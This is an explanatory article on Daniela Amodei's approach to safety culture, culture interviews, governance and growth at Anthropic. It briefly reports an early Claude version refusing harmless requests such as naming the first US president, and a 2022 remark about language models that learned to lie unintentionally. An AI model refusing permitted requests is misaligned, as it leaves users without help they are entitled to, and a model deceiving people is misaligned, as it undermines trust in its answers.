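# Daniela Amodei on safety culture and mission-driven hiring at Anthropic

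## What is Daniela Amodei's role, and what does she mean by culture?

Daniela Amodei is president and one of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. She runs much of its organisation and business, and her brother Dario Amodei is its chief executive. She also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October before the company first sold shares to the public. In talks and interviews since 2022, she has explained how she thinks a company can hire for its mission, settle disagreements and keep safety central while growing very fast.

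Her views reach the public mostly through friendly interviews on podcasts, on stage at Stanford, and in advice to founders filmed by a venture capital firm. The hosts usually ask how she did it and seldom challenge her answers. A rare exception comes in Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), where a student asked how a company that speaks of doing no harm could work with the US military. No internal documents back up her account. The talks are therefore good evidence of what she intends but rather poor evidence of how the company runs from day to day.

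### Career and division of work

Amodei studied English literature. After graduating in 2009, she worked in global health, on a congressional campaign and on Capitol Hill, as Cox recounts in *Dispatch from Anthropic* (2026). In 2013 she joined Stripe, a payments company that then had about 40 employees. She managed recruiting and later led risk operations as the company grew to about 1,500 people. In 2018 she moved to OpenAI, where she managed the people team and the research engineering teams before becoming vice president of safety and policy.

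At the end of 2020 she, her brother and five colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Her earliest account of why they left is in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. She said the founders wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed about AI research and AI safety. They would train large models and do safety research on those same models. She described capabilities work as a central pillar, with safety research winding around it like a helix.

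Four years later she placed more emphasis on the kind of organisation they wanted. In a conversation at Stanford's business school, published by McDowell (2026), the interviewer asked directly why the founders had left OpenAI. Amodei said they had been running towards a company with safety and responsibility at the forefront of its work, not away from something. She named no dispute with OpenAI, and said only that it had come to seem easier to build what they had in mind in a new company.

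The seven founders already knew each other well. Amodei had known two of the others for about 15 years, and she and Dario had between them managed the other five at OpenAI, so the group had practice giving each other feedback. She has since called the founders' and early employees' agreement about the mission "sort of miraculous". But old friends and former colleagues might have got along under almost any written values, so their harmony is weak evidence that her methods work among strangers.

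She told the Stanford eCorner audience that she and Dario split the work almost exactly as a textbook would divide it between a president and a chief executive. He thinks about where the field is heading over roughly five years and sets the research direction. She works with the senior leadership team to grow the company and manage its products and business. She attributes the arrangement to clarity about who is responsible for what.

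She was also frank about the limits of being a generalist. When the product, engineering and sales teams disagree, she may not know any of the three subjects well enough to say who is right, so her job is to find the person who does. That probably explains some of her interest in culture, because a president who cannot settle a technical argument on its merits depends a good deal on how other people conduct it. She shares the work on culture with the chief executive, who spends 40% of his time on it, according to Meyer's blog post on the company, *Mission as Management*.

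### Why the founders chose an unusual legal form

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. For Anthropic, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Amodei told the Stanford students in 2024 that the founders had considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation. They wanted to issue shares and take investors' money like a normal company, but also to have some protection from lawsuits if they put safety before revenue. For example, she said, if Anthropic were unsure that a hypothetical Claude 7 was safe enough, it could hold back the release with less risk of a shareholder lawsuit. "It's not perfect," she added. Anthropic has since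 made a roughly similar decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the company's corporate form lets directors consider the public but does not make them answer to it. Directors may therefore hold a model back, but they are not legally obliged to. To address this, the founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of the company's directors. Under the 2026 share structure, those directors make up a majority of the board.

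The founders have still kept a great deal of power. A company owned by the seven of them will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, though it has no say over the directors the Trust elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the structure does more to keep investors from overriding the founders than to protect the public from the founders' judgement. Amodei is one of the seven founders and chairs the board.

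The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published policy on how it assesses dangerous capabilities in its models and what it does about them. The first version, which appeared in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections that a model at each level would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Amodei described the policy to the students as a public statement of how the company would measure certain risks and respond to any that worried it. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework when it announced a full rewrite in February 2026. The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

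### What she means by safety

All of these arrangements depend on people who are willing to use them, and on what those people think safety means. Amodei thinks the term "AI safety" has become overloaded. In the McDowell interview, she describes it as "radical responsibility" for the technology the company develops, and gives social media as a warning.

She said the people who built those platforms wanted fast growth, so they picked measures of growth and built towards them. They did not set out to give teenage girls eating disorders. Radical responsibility would have meant thinking early on about how the product could go wrong, including unintended side effects, and preventing some of them in advance. She admitted that the comparison is a little unfair, since AI companies can learn from an earlier generation's mistakes.

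The safety issues she listed in that conversation included the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, cyber warfare, child safety, users' wellbeing, misinformation and election integrity. Most of these are harms that people cause with the technology or suffer while using it. In 2022 she had talked more about the behaviour of the models themselves, such as large language models that, as she put it, had worked out how to lie unintentionally. The change may be due to her audience, since listeners to a podcast about existential risk want different examples than business students do.

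In the social media story, decent people caused harm by working towards a target. Good intentions among the staff would not have been enough to prevent it, which is why Amodei's idea of culture is useful here.

### Culture, and the nuclear industry's version of it

Amodei gave her fullest definition in January 2026, in *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, a podcast from the investment firm Sixth Street. She described culture as what people say, what they do, and which behaviours the company "quietly" rewards or doesn't. The rewards are the hardest part to fake. If a company's posters praise caution but its last five promotions went to the people who shipped fastest, new employees will learn from the promotions.

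Anthropic often polls its staff about what it is like to work there. Amodei says the answers include high integrity, "mission alignment" (commitment to the company's stated purpose), "kind but direct" and "low politics", by which she means that people raise disagreements openly and not behind a colleague's back. She regards these as behaviours that a manager can observe and reinforce, provided the company writes them down and builds them into its processes.

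Nuclear engineers have a stricter idea of what such a culture is for. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues at a nuclear plant the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The group accepted that attitudes are intangible but argued that they leave tangible signs an assessor can look for. For example, an assessor can check whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, and what managers tell people who are impatient because a safety problem has delayed the plant's restart.

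Amodei's account agrees with this in several places. The nuclear group also wrote that pay at a plant should not depend on output alone. It wanted operators to judge people's attitudes to safety when selecting and promoting them, which resembles the purpose of Anthropic's separate culture interview.

The nuclear definition puts safety first, ahead of production when the two conflict. Amodei's definition describes how culture works in any organization. It doesn't include a ranking of priorities for Anthropic, so that has to come from somewhere else, presumably the company's written values.

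They also differ over evidence. The advisory group expected every organisation that read its report to answer "But this is what we do already", so it added a long appendix of questions for self-examination and recommended bringing in outside experts. The IAEA has since published a fuller model of the traits of a strong safety culture, which organisations can use to measure their progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. In the Sixth Street conversation, Amodei bases her description of Anthropic's culture on her own observation and on what employees tell the company.

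A nuclear plant is easier to inspect than an AI company because its operators have written procedures and a fairly good idea of what can fail. Amodei says the newest AI models improve so quickly that Anthropic does not fully understand how serious the risks are, or even what all of them are. It is hard to write a checklist for such risks, so a company in this position has to rely more on the judgement of its staff.

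### The seven values and her test for them

Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company's careers page, sets out seven values:

- Act for the global good: make the decisions that turn out best for humanity in the long run, and be willing to act very boldly.
- Hold light and shade: keep both the great risks and the great benefits of AI in view.
- Be good to our users, a group that takes in customers, policymakers, colleagues and anyone whom the technology affects.
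- Ignite a race to the top on safety, so that AI developers have to compete on it.
- Do the simple thing that works: start with the plainest solution and improve it, since results count for more than clever methods.
- Be helpful, honest, and harmless. Anthropic uses the same three words for what it wants from Claude. Applied to staff, they cover trust, low ego and repairing relationships.
- Put the mission first, and let it be the final arbiter in decisions.

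In *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), a short film from the venture capital firm Bain Capital Ventures, Amodei advises founders to write their values down as early as they can and to attach examples. She also offers one way to judge a list like this, which is that anyone who hears a value explained should know what they will do differently because of it.

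Amodei gives "be kind but direct" as an example of a value that fails, because, she says, one person's kind is another person's direct. Suppose two engineers each find a worrying test result two days before a launch, and both follow the value as they understand it. One, wanting to be kind, mentions the result softly at the end of a long message, and the launch team misses it. The other, wanting to be direct, tells the whole company that the team has been careless.

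Amodei does not supply a better wording, but one that passes her test might be: when you disagree with a colleague's decision, tell that colleague first, the same day, with your evidence and without guessing at motives. An engineer who reads this knows to write to the head of the launch that afternoon. A manager can later check whether the engineer did so and reward it, and an interviewer can ask candidates about a time they did something similar. Amodei comes close to this wording when she later explains low politics, telling people to have the uncomfortable conversation with the person concerned.

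Anthropic's own list contains almost the phrase she warned against. Under "Be helpful, honest, and harmless", it says that staff "communicate kindly and directly". The next words, about assuming good intentions even in disagreement, narrow this a little. The company may well have internal examples that narrow it further, but the published line falls short of its president's standard.

Some of the others give clearer guidance. An engineer with two designs can use "Do the simple thing that works" to decide which one to try first. "Harmless" is vague, but in February 2024 Amodei answered the student's question about the military with a rule that a salesperson can apply. Anthropic judged the use and not the customer, so an institution could use Claude to process employee records but not for weapons.

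The practical effect of "Hold light and shade" is less clear. Amodei told Sixth Street that it comes up in many decisions and looks very different now that Anthropic serves Fortune 500 companies than it did before the company had a product. She did not name a decision that it had changed.

"Put the mission first" may provide the ranking that her definition of culture lacks. But Anthropic also argues that good safety research depends on building the most advanced models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. Two employees who disagree about whether to release a model can therefore both appeal to the mission, and the value alone doesn't determine which of them should give way.

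Her test would not catch this kind of problem, because it measures only whether a value changes what people do. A rule to release something new every Friday would easily pass. The IAEA group's rule that a plant must not encourage high output if this compromises safety is just as concrete, and it also gives safety priority when the two conflict.

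## How does she say a company should hire for its mission?

Amodei's main tool for hiring is the culture interview, which assesses a candidate's values and ways of working. In the Bain Capital Ventures film, she told founders that Anthropic had held culture interviews "since day one". They are separate from the technical interviews, which test whether the candidate can do the work.

She recommends it because interviewers without one go by "vibes". She says they like someone, notice that the person is rather like them, and suggest an offer. A company that hires this way ends up with people who resemble its interviewers and who may or may not care about its mission.

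### How the culture interview works

Most of the work comes before anyone meets a candidate. The founders use their written values to choose the qualities they want in new employees, and decide how interviewers will assess each one. Interviewers then try to assess every candidate as objectively as they can. Amodei adds that the interview shows candidates what the company is like, which presumably leads some to withdraw.

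In January 2026, the host of the Sixth Street podcast asked whether she had a reliable way to screen for empathy and the ability to work with others. She said Anthropic had perfected its culture interview over five years, and she named three qualities that it looks for:

- Mission alignment: candidates want to join because they care about the company's public benefit mission.
- Integrity: they have made difficult decisions in their lives to stand up for their values.
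- Collaboration: they work well with other people.

She kept the rest to herself because she didn't want to give all the interview topics away.

Candidates can show integrity without sharing Anthropic's values, since Amodei wants people who have stood up for their own, "whatever those are". The criterion also directs the conversation to past actions, which is useful because anyone can say that honesty matters. In a hypothetical interview, a salesperson describes losing a commission after warning a client that a product would not do what the client needed. The interviewer can ask how large the commission was, what the manager said afterwards, and whether the candidate would do the same again. A candidate who made the story up will struggle to answer.

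*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that relies largely on anonymous sources, describes the interview in more detail. The interviewer is an employee nominated by colleagues. Candidates talk about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero.

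Not every applicant is asked the question in that form. A former employee told Mills that the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, and some applicants remember only a general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Two former employees, possibly including the same one, said the question had not always been part of the process. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site where employees discuss their workplaces, place it in 2025. The interview may well be as old as the company, as Amodei says, but its best-known question seems to be newer.

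The loose script makes it harder to follow her advice to be objective. If interviewers ask one candidate to imagine losing a fortune and another to discuss trade-offs in general, they are comparing answers to different questions. Occupational psychologists have generally found that structured interviews, in which everyone answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale, predict job performance better than free conversation.

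That finding supports Amodei's case against hiring on vibes, but it is less useful for hiring for the mission. Such research usually measures job performance by supervisors' ratings of ordinary work. It is much harder to measure whether someone would speak up about an unsafe model the week before its launch, because the occasion seldom arises. Amodei gives no figures on how people who did well in the interview behaved later.

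### The people she looks for

In the McDowell interview, Amodei told Stanford students that she thinks of herself as a generalist. She joked that anyone who looked through her background would wonder what she was good at, since she is neither a lawyer nor a computer scientist. She thinks the ability to learn across many disciplines is underrated, especially when it comes with a wish to have an impact, and says she often sees it in the people Anthropic hires. In her view, the job description for every startup role except engineer is to be curious, smart and eager to help.

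In 2022, when Anthropic had about 35 employees and badly needed more engineers, she also told the Future of Life Institute podcast that engineers didn't always need machine learning experience, though it helped. She said many of the company's best machine learning engineers had come from ordinary software or infrastructure work. Anthropic also hired physicists, neuroscientists and computational biologists. Staff taught each other through small courses, including one that introduced colleagues in operations and policy to transformers, the design behind large language models.

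She gave two reasons for hiring people from outside AI. The field was still young, so looking beyond it gave the company more talented people to choose from, and a wider range of perspectives made research more robust. Dario Amodei agreed, saying he was surprised how often people from other fields thought about problems differently, even when they weren't directly applying what they had learned there.

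Daniela Amodei also said two impulses united the staff at that time. One was a desire to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits, which is close to what she now calls mission alignment. The other was a deep curiosity about how AI systems work, the kind that makes people want to measure and predict them. By 2026 she spoke of curiosity more generally, which makes sense for a company with many jobs outside research. Integrity and collaboration probably needed less testing in the early days, when most employees had already worked together elsewhere.

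She now puts much more weight on people skills. She told ABC News that Anthropic looks for great communicators with high emotional intelligence who are kind, compassionate and curious, and who want to help others (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic cofounder says studying the humanities will be ‘more important than ever’*). She expects the humanities to matter more, partly because AI models are already very good at science and mathematics.

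Her reasoning depends on which parts of a job AI will take over. On the Sixth Street podcast, she recalled a diagram by Anthropic's product chief at the time, showing hands-on coding as only about 20% of a developer's work. Developers spend the rest of their time designing systems, finding out what customers want, and working with designers and product managers. If AI writes more of the code, those other tasks become a larger part of the job, and a company gains more from hiring people who do them well.

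The prediction may not hold for long, because people skills may be less scarce than Amodei expects if AI also becomes good at the human side of work. She says she used to think Claude could never do her job as a manager. Then she asked it how to coach an employee through a difficult situation, and it gave her a really good answer. But she also says people like dealing with other people, however good the software gets.

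Hiring for the warm qualities on this list could also produce a staff who avoid giving each other bad news. The list includes "kind", a word she warned founders is vague. Her advice in *Lessons for founders from Frameworks for Growth season 1* (2025), the security software company Vanta's summary of its interview series, helps correct for this. She advises founders to hire for intellectual honesty as well as talent, especially in new industries, and to look for people who can have uncomfortable but constructive conversations.

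In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Dario Amodei described similar preferences to Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Digital Journal's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026) covers their conversation. Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026) reports that he prefers people with low egos who work well in teams and care about the public benefit. He also said that Anthropic had rejected many very talented candidates who lacked such qualities, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Anthropic News* (2026).

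Turning away talented people hurts a company, so if the company does it often, that is better evidence of its priorities than any list of values. But he was talking to investors at an event held by one of the offering's lead underwriters, so he had a strong reason to make the culture sound good.

### Mission and money

Amodei thinks people do more when they care about what they are working on. She told the Stanford students that the most important thing they could do was follow something they were passionate about, because it would keep them going through "the times when it's not fun". She also says they don't have to choose between doing good and succeeding in business, and that the desire to do good correlates strongly with doing well.

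A mission can attract candidates whom a competitor with the same money would miss. Amodei's best example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. She told Sixth Street that people came to Anthropic to work on it, but they also interviewed at other companies and said they would be more interested if those companies had an interpretability team. Some competitors then set one up.

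Dario Amodei deliberately encourages other companies to copy Anthropic's practices. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026) describes a blog post of 30 November 2026 in which he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made the difference. At a conference in 2024, he said that after five people have done this, the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing as Anthropic. This may be good for the industry, but each time the tactic works, Anthropic loses a recruiting advantage.

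These stories are decent evidence that some candidates care what a company does. They don't show that the same people would have accepted less money, since Anthropic's shares have also made its staff rich. A better test would be to count the candidates who turn down higher offers elsewhere. According to Mills, Anthropic makes standard offers and doesn't negotiate. That may put off a few of the people who care most about pay, though a standard offer can still be very large.

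### Candidates can rehearse the answers

With so much money at stake, candidates have good reason to practise. Mills, citing Bloomberg, reports that some pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Much of this preparation is probably technical, but presumably some candidates practise for the culture interview too.

The stock question is especially easy to prepare for. It has been publicly available online since August 2026, the answer the company hopes for is fairly obvious, and candidates give up nothing by saying it. One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly, telling the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero and that they wanted to do the most good while building a sustainable business. They got the impression that the interviewer didn't like this answer.

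It is only one anonymous post, and the writer may have misread the interviewer. But the answer is close to what Amodei herself tells audiences, that safety and revenue conflict less than people would expect. If interviewers mark that answer down, they risk favouring candidates who are willing to sound more heroic than they are.

Amodei keeps some of the criteria secret, which is a partial defence against insincere candidates, but it gets weaker as more people go through the process and compare notes. Asking about past decisions, which also interest her, should remain more effective because an interviewer can keep asking for details. A good liar can invent them, but that is harder than agreeing that safety matters.

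The written application has the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic asked applicants to answer "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words and told them it needed to see how they communicated without AI. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* is more permissive, encouraging candidates to prepare for interviews with Claude as long as the ideas and experience are their own. The company also uses Claude to develop interview questions, so some candidates may be preparing with the same tool that helped write their questions.

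### Agreement on the mission can narrow dissent

Even if every candidate is sincere, a company that hires for shared beliefs may end up with too few people who will say when it is wrong.

The Amodeis see large benefits in trust and common purpose, which Dario Amodei called "enormous force multipliers" in the 2022 podcast. He gave the example of computing power, which AI researchers always want more of. Two researchers with different agendas will fight over it, but if they trust each other and share a purpose, one can give way without feeling cheated.

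Daniela Amodei responds to the worry about dissent by saying she wants people who argue. In the Vanta interview, she said that values that create no tension are "probably too bland". In 2022 she also said that the staff held a range of views. Some were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they worried especially about long-term harms from AI. Others cared more about current and near-term harms. She thought both views were compatible with the company's goals.

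That is real disagreement, but mostly about how to pursue the mission. Interviews that test for mission alignment will probably screen out most people who think Anthropic should not be building advanced AI at all, or that the risks are largely imaginary. A company can't run with staff who object to its product. But if Anthropic's central bet is mistaken, the people best placed to notice may be those it would never hire, so it needs another way to hear from them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it, which suggests that some of this criticism now comes from former allies.

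### Wealth changes who applies

According to Fore, the average employee's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $40 million at the price of the November 2026 share offering. Three months earlier, one of Mills's sources said Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Nolan lists "IPO hopefuls" as one of the groups in the company's culture clash.

A change in the applicants can change the staff even if the interview stays just as good. Suppose 90% of candidates who are mainly driven by the mission pass the interview, 30% of the others pass, and the company hires everyone who passes. The table shows the results for 100 candidates, first when 60 are mission-driven and then when only 30 are. All the numbers are invented.

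| | 60 mission-driven candidates | 30 mission-driven candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-driven candidates who pass | 54 | 27 |
| Other candidates who pass | 12 | 21 |
| Total hired | 66 | 48 |
| Mission-driven share of hires | 82% | 56% |

To get back to 82% mission-driven hires with the weaker pool, the company would have to pass only about 9% of the other candidates at interview, down from 30%. It would then hire 33 of every 100 candidates, half as many as before, at a time when it wants to grow quickly. If coaching instead raised the other candidates' pass rate to 60%, only 39% of the hires from the weaker pool would be mission-driven.

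Most candidates probably want both to do some good and to be well paid. Wealth may even help safety in one respect, since an employee who already has millions can afford to object to a decision or resign over it.

Amodei gave all these interviews before the share offering and doesn't discuss how wealth might change who applies. She came closest in January 2026, when she told Sixth Street that the founders and early employees came because of the mission. That is easy to believe of people who joined a small research company with no product. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees at the time of that interview and 5,300 by the offering, so more than half of its staff had joined in between.

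## How does she try to keep safety central as the company grows?

Anthropic had seven people in 2021, all founders. Amodei told the Stanford eCorner audience in February 2024 that it had 350. Lightspeed's *How Anthropic is building better, safer AI models* (2025), a venture capital firm's write-up of an interview from the previous autumn, says it had more than 800. Amodei told Sixth Street in January 2026 that it had 2,500, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 3,500 that October in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. The company had 5,300 employees by the share offering in November, so the October figure was probably already out of date.

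Even if all 800 or so people in Lightspeed's count had stayed, they would make up only 23% of the 3,500 staff in October, so more than three quarters of the staff had been at Anthropic for about two years or less. With 5,300 employees, that share rises to about 85%.

Most employees learned the company's habits from a manager who may have joined only six months earlier, rather than from the founders. The seven founders could each know how all the others behaved under pressure, but in a company of 3,500 people, each employee is a stranger to nearly all the others.

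### Preparing people for growth

Amodei told the Stanford students that running Anthropic was like watching the same film for the third time, after Stripe and OpenAI. At the start of every year, she writes a document telling staff what to expect from growth alone over the next 12 months. Colleagues who haven't worked at a fast-growing company are often alarmed that they no longer know how to find information. She tells them this is normal, because 300 people communicate differently from 30 and the company has to add processes.

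The warning gives managers time to fix things before they break. At a company of 100 people, for example, everyone may know which researcher to ask about a worrying test result. At 1,000, half the engineers have never heard of that researcher, so by then the company needs a proper channel for raising such concerns.

Her experience is a limited guide, though, because Stripe had about 1,500 people when she left, and Anthropic passed that size before the end of 2025. She admits that the yearly document isn't perfect, and it has probably become harder to write.

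She uses frequent staff polls to check how the culture changes as the company grows, since 2,500 people will not interact as seven old friends did. The answers she quotes are all flattering. It would be more useful to know whether people who joined last spring answer differently from people who joined in 2022, and how many employees have kept a safety concern to themselves, but she doesn't discuss either.

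### Getting disagreements into the open

Amodei is strict about keeping office politics to a minimum. She told Sixth Street that the company has "no tolerance" for going behind a colleague's back, and that anyone with something to say can find a respectful way to say it to that colleague.

This matters for safety because a worry shared only in private may never reach anyone who can act on it. But the rule is much easier for a vice president to follow than for a junior engineer with a concern about their own manager. Aviation has confidential reporting schemes for people in that position, while in the channels Amodei describes in her interviews, everyone can see who is speaking.

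One of these is the notebook, a Slack channel where an employee posts thoughts for others to read and comment on. Anyone can start one. Amodei writes in hers about culture, decision-making and the models, and staff can also ask about her posts at all-hands meetings. She wants employees to see that the leaders don't have all the answers, and she wants more opinions early in the process.

Asking for feedback early is sensible because an engineer who spots a flaw in a rough post can change the plan with a two-line comment. Once three teams have built on the plan, addressing the same objection may take months of work. The openness may also discourage people from objecting, since a new employee who disagrees with a post in the president's notebook does so in front of the whole company.

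Dario Amodei estimates that he spends up to 40% of his time on culture. Part of that time goes to a talk he gives every two weeks, called a "DVQ", short for Dario Vision Quest. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he brings a three- or four-page document and speaks for about an hour, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. A large fraction of the company attends, in person or online. He also answers questions and keeps an active Slack channel.

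He told the journalist Emily Chang, in the documentary *Inside Anthropic* (2026), that the talks leave him feeling that 3,000 people are "on the same page as me". Such agreement helps a company hold a difficult position in public. It is less helpful if the shared view is wrong, so the questions afterwards matter at least as much as the talks.

Daniela Amodei says the leadership team sets the example. A member who disagrees with a decision will say so and ask to go back over how the group reached it. According to the documentary, the whole team reports to her and nobody reports to Dario, so the team's candour depends a good deal on how she takes criticism.

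Her brother is one check on her. She told students in the McDowell interview that they can sometimes tell each other things that nobody else in the company can. For example, Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that she tells him when staff have misunderstood him, and he tells her when she is coming across as cranky.

Anthropic's performance reviews include upward feedback, in which employees assess their manager. Amodei uploads the feedback from her direct reports to Claude, which has sometimes flagged a point on which she hasn't improved in the past year. She also uses Claude on the reviews she writes. Some people have reported to her for three or four years, and Claude can pick out a problem that she and an employee have kept returning to in that time without noticing.

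Amodei talks about performance reviews mainly as a way to gain self-awareness and coach people better. Her definition of culture, though, includes what a company quietly rewards, and reviews usually affect who gets promoted. She doesn't say whether an engineer who delays a launch over a safety concern gets a better or worse review for it.

This discussion takes time, and Amodei admits that the leaders sometimes take longer because they want to reach the right answer. The delay may be worthwhile for a safety decision, but it becomes a problem if every decision is handled the same way.

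### Leading specialists without being one

Amodei has managed researchers whose work she could not do herself. She told the Stanford students in 2024 that this doesn't work in every case. She could not have told researchers how to train Claude 2, so the team needs a strong technical leader to set the direction, a role her brother fills at Anthropic.

She concentrates on the parts of management that she thinks are similar in every team, whether its members are researchers or salespeople:

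- What is the problem?
- How many people and how much money will it take to fix?
- What is the goal, and how will the team know that it has succeeded?

She learned enough of the technical language to do this by asking questions until she understood the answers. She credits patient colleagues, six years working with engineers at Stripe, and growing up with a physicist.

When two technical leaders who reported to her disagreed, she didn't decide between them. She told them they would have to talk about it and work it out either way, and that her job was to support them while they did.

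This is often the best approach. If two researchers disagree about whether a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, they can usually design a better test, and a ruling from a manager who understands the subject less well would add little. The approach works less well when there is a deadline. Suppose the model is due out on Thursday and the better test will take two weeks. If nobody steps in, the company will release the model without anyone having decided that the worried researcher was wrong. A company that wants to put safety first needs a rule for what happens while the argument continues, such as delaying the launch.

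Disputes between product, engineering and sales are harder to hand back, because each side knows different things. Amodei admits that her limited depth is a drawback here, and she relies on finding the right expert. But her choice of expert can determine the answer. A sales director can tell her how many customers will leave if the launch is delayed, while a security researcher can tell her what attackers could do with the model. Both may be right, but neither can tell her how much risk the company should accept to keep those customers, so someone in her position still has to make that judgement.

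She also tries to prevent disputes by choosing leaders who work well together. Amodei, who studied literature and music and played the flute in college, compares the leadership team to an orchestra. She told Sixth Street that finding the best oboist isn't enough, and she also asks whether that oboist will play well with the clarinettist. In a company, this could mean rejecting the most brilliant candidate for head of engineering because they can't work with the head of safety.

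### Why she thinks safety is good for business

Amodei thinks Anthropic's sales team and safety researchers mostly want the same thing. Most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, which tend to avoid risk, so safety can help sales. She told the students in the McDowell interview that no business customer is hoping Claude will "hallucinate more", meaning make up more facts.

Amodei had argued for years that safety helps Anthropic win customers, telling Lightspeed that it was often "an accelerant" to adoption. In 2024 she said that customers' most common request about model quality was to cut the hallucination rate to zero. She also said that insurance, healthcare and legal companies, which are usually slow to adopt new technology, had been among Anthropic's keenest customers because they value trustworthiness. By 2026 she was also saying that competitors had copied some of Anthropic's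 guardrails because they needed them to win the same customers.

Dario Amodei makes a related argument for selling to businesses. He told Kahn that companies serving consumers tend to end up selling advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. A company that sells to businesses has less reason to do so.

Kahn found some support for the siblings' view outside the company. An executive at the software company Salesforce said its customers, especially in finance and healthcare, had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors.

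Amodei also says Anthropic turns down sales. In 2024, when Fortune 500 companies were "knocking down our door", she told the Stanford students that a few times a week she talked with a customer about what AI could do for them. Some wanted things Claude could not yet do, such as solve their staffing problems or act as a manager. She would tell them so, write down their biggest problems and invite them to come back in six months. She said the company didn't want to mislead a customer to close a deal and "get your logo".

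This is honest, and probably also good business, since a customer who buys a product that doesn't work is unlikely to buy again. Turning customers away is also easier when there are plenty of others. Anthropic was less open about its prices. In 2025 it reduced the number of requests paying subscribers could make, which Kahn calls "a stealth price hike". Amodei acknowledged that the company had not communicated its price changes well.

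### Customers pay for reliability

The argument is flawed because a reliable model is not quite the same as a safe one. A bank loses money if Claude invents a figure in a loan report, but if Claude helps a stranger design a dangerous virus, the bank suffers no more than anyone else, so it has little reason to pay extra to prevent that. Market demand will therefore tend to produce too little protection against catastrophes, even if every customer is sensible.

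Kahn's reporting also supports this objection. He concludes that businesses choose Claude largely because it does their work better, particularly coding. The design software company Figma chose it for a new product because its code was "consistently impressive". Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, by which she meant that it does what they ask. A model that does what customers ask could still be dangerous in the wrong hands.

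Safeguards that stop a user from tricking Claude into revealing a company's secrets may also stop someone from tricking it into explaining how to make a weapon. But other safeguards make the product worse for honest users. Amodei told the Stanford students that an early version of Claude was so cautious that it would refuse to name the first US president, express concern for the user's wellbeing and link to a harm prevention website. She said a perfectly harmless model is possible, but it wouldn't be very helpful.

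By May 2026 she had changed her argument. She told the business school students that safety and revenue had been "100% in alignment" until fairly recently, but now "the tension is about time". The models were improving so fast that Anthropic needed longer to understand and reduce the risks, while customers wanted the new models immediately. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) covered the talk on 8 May.

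She comes closest to answering the objection when she says that customers will sometimes want something that isn't yet safe to sell, and that the company then has to return to its mission and make them wait.

### Holding back Mythos

Her example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model at the time, with dramatic improvements in coding and cybersecurity. It was very good at finding software flaws, which made it useful both to people who fix software and to people who break into it.

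Anthropic therefore gave it only to a limited group, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations also received access. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model as strong. By then Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

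Amodei said it was uncomfortable to explain this to customers, who believed in cyber defence but still wanted the model. Anthropic told them releasing it would be irresponsible until the company was confident that "all of the patching that needs to be done" had been done.

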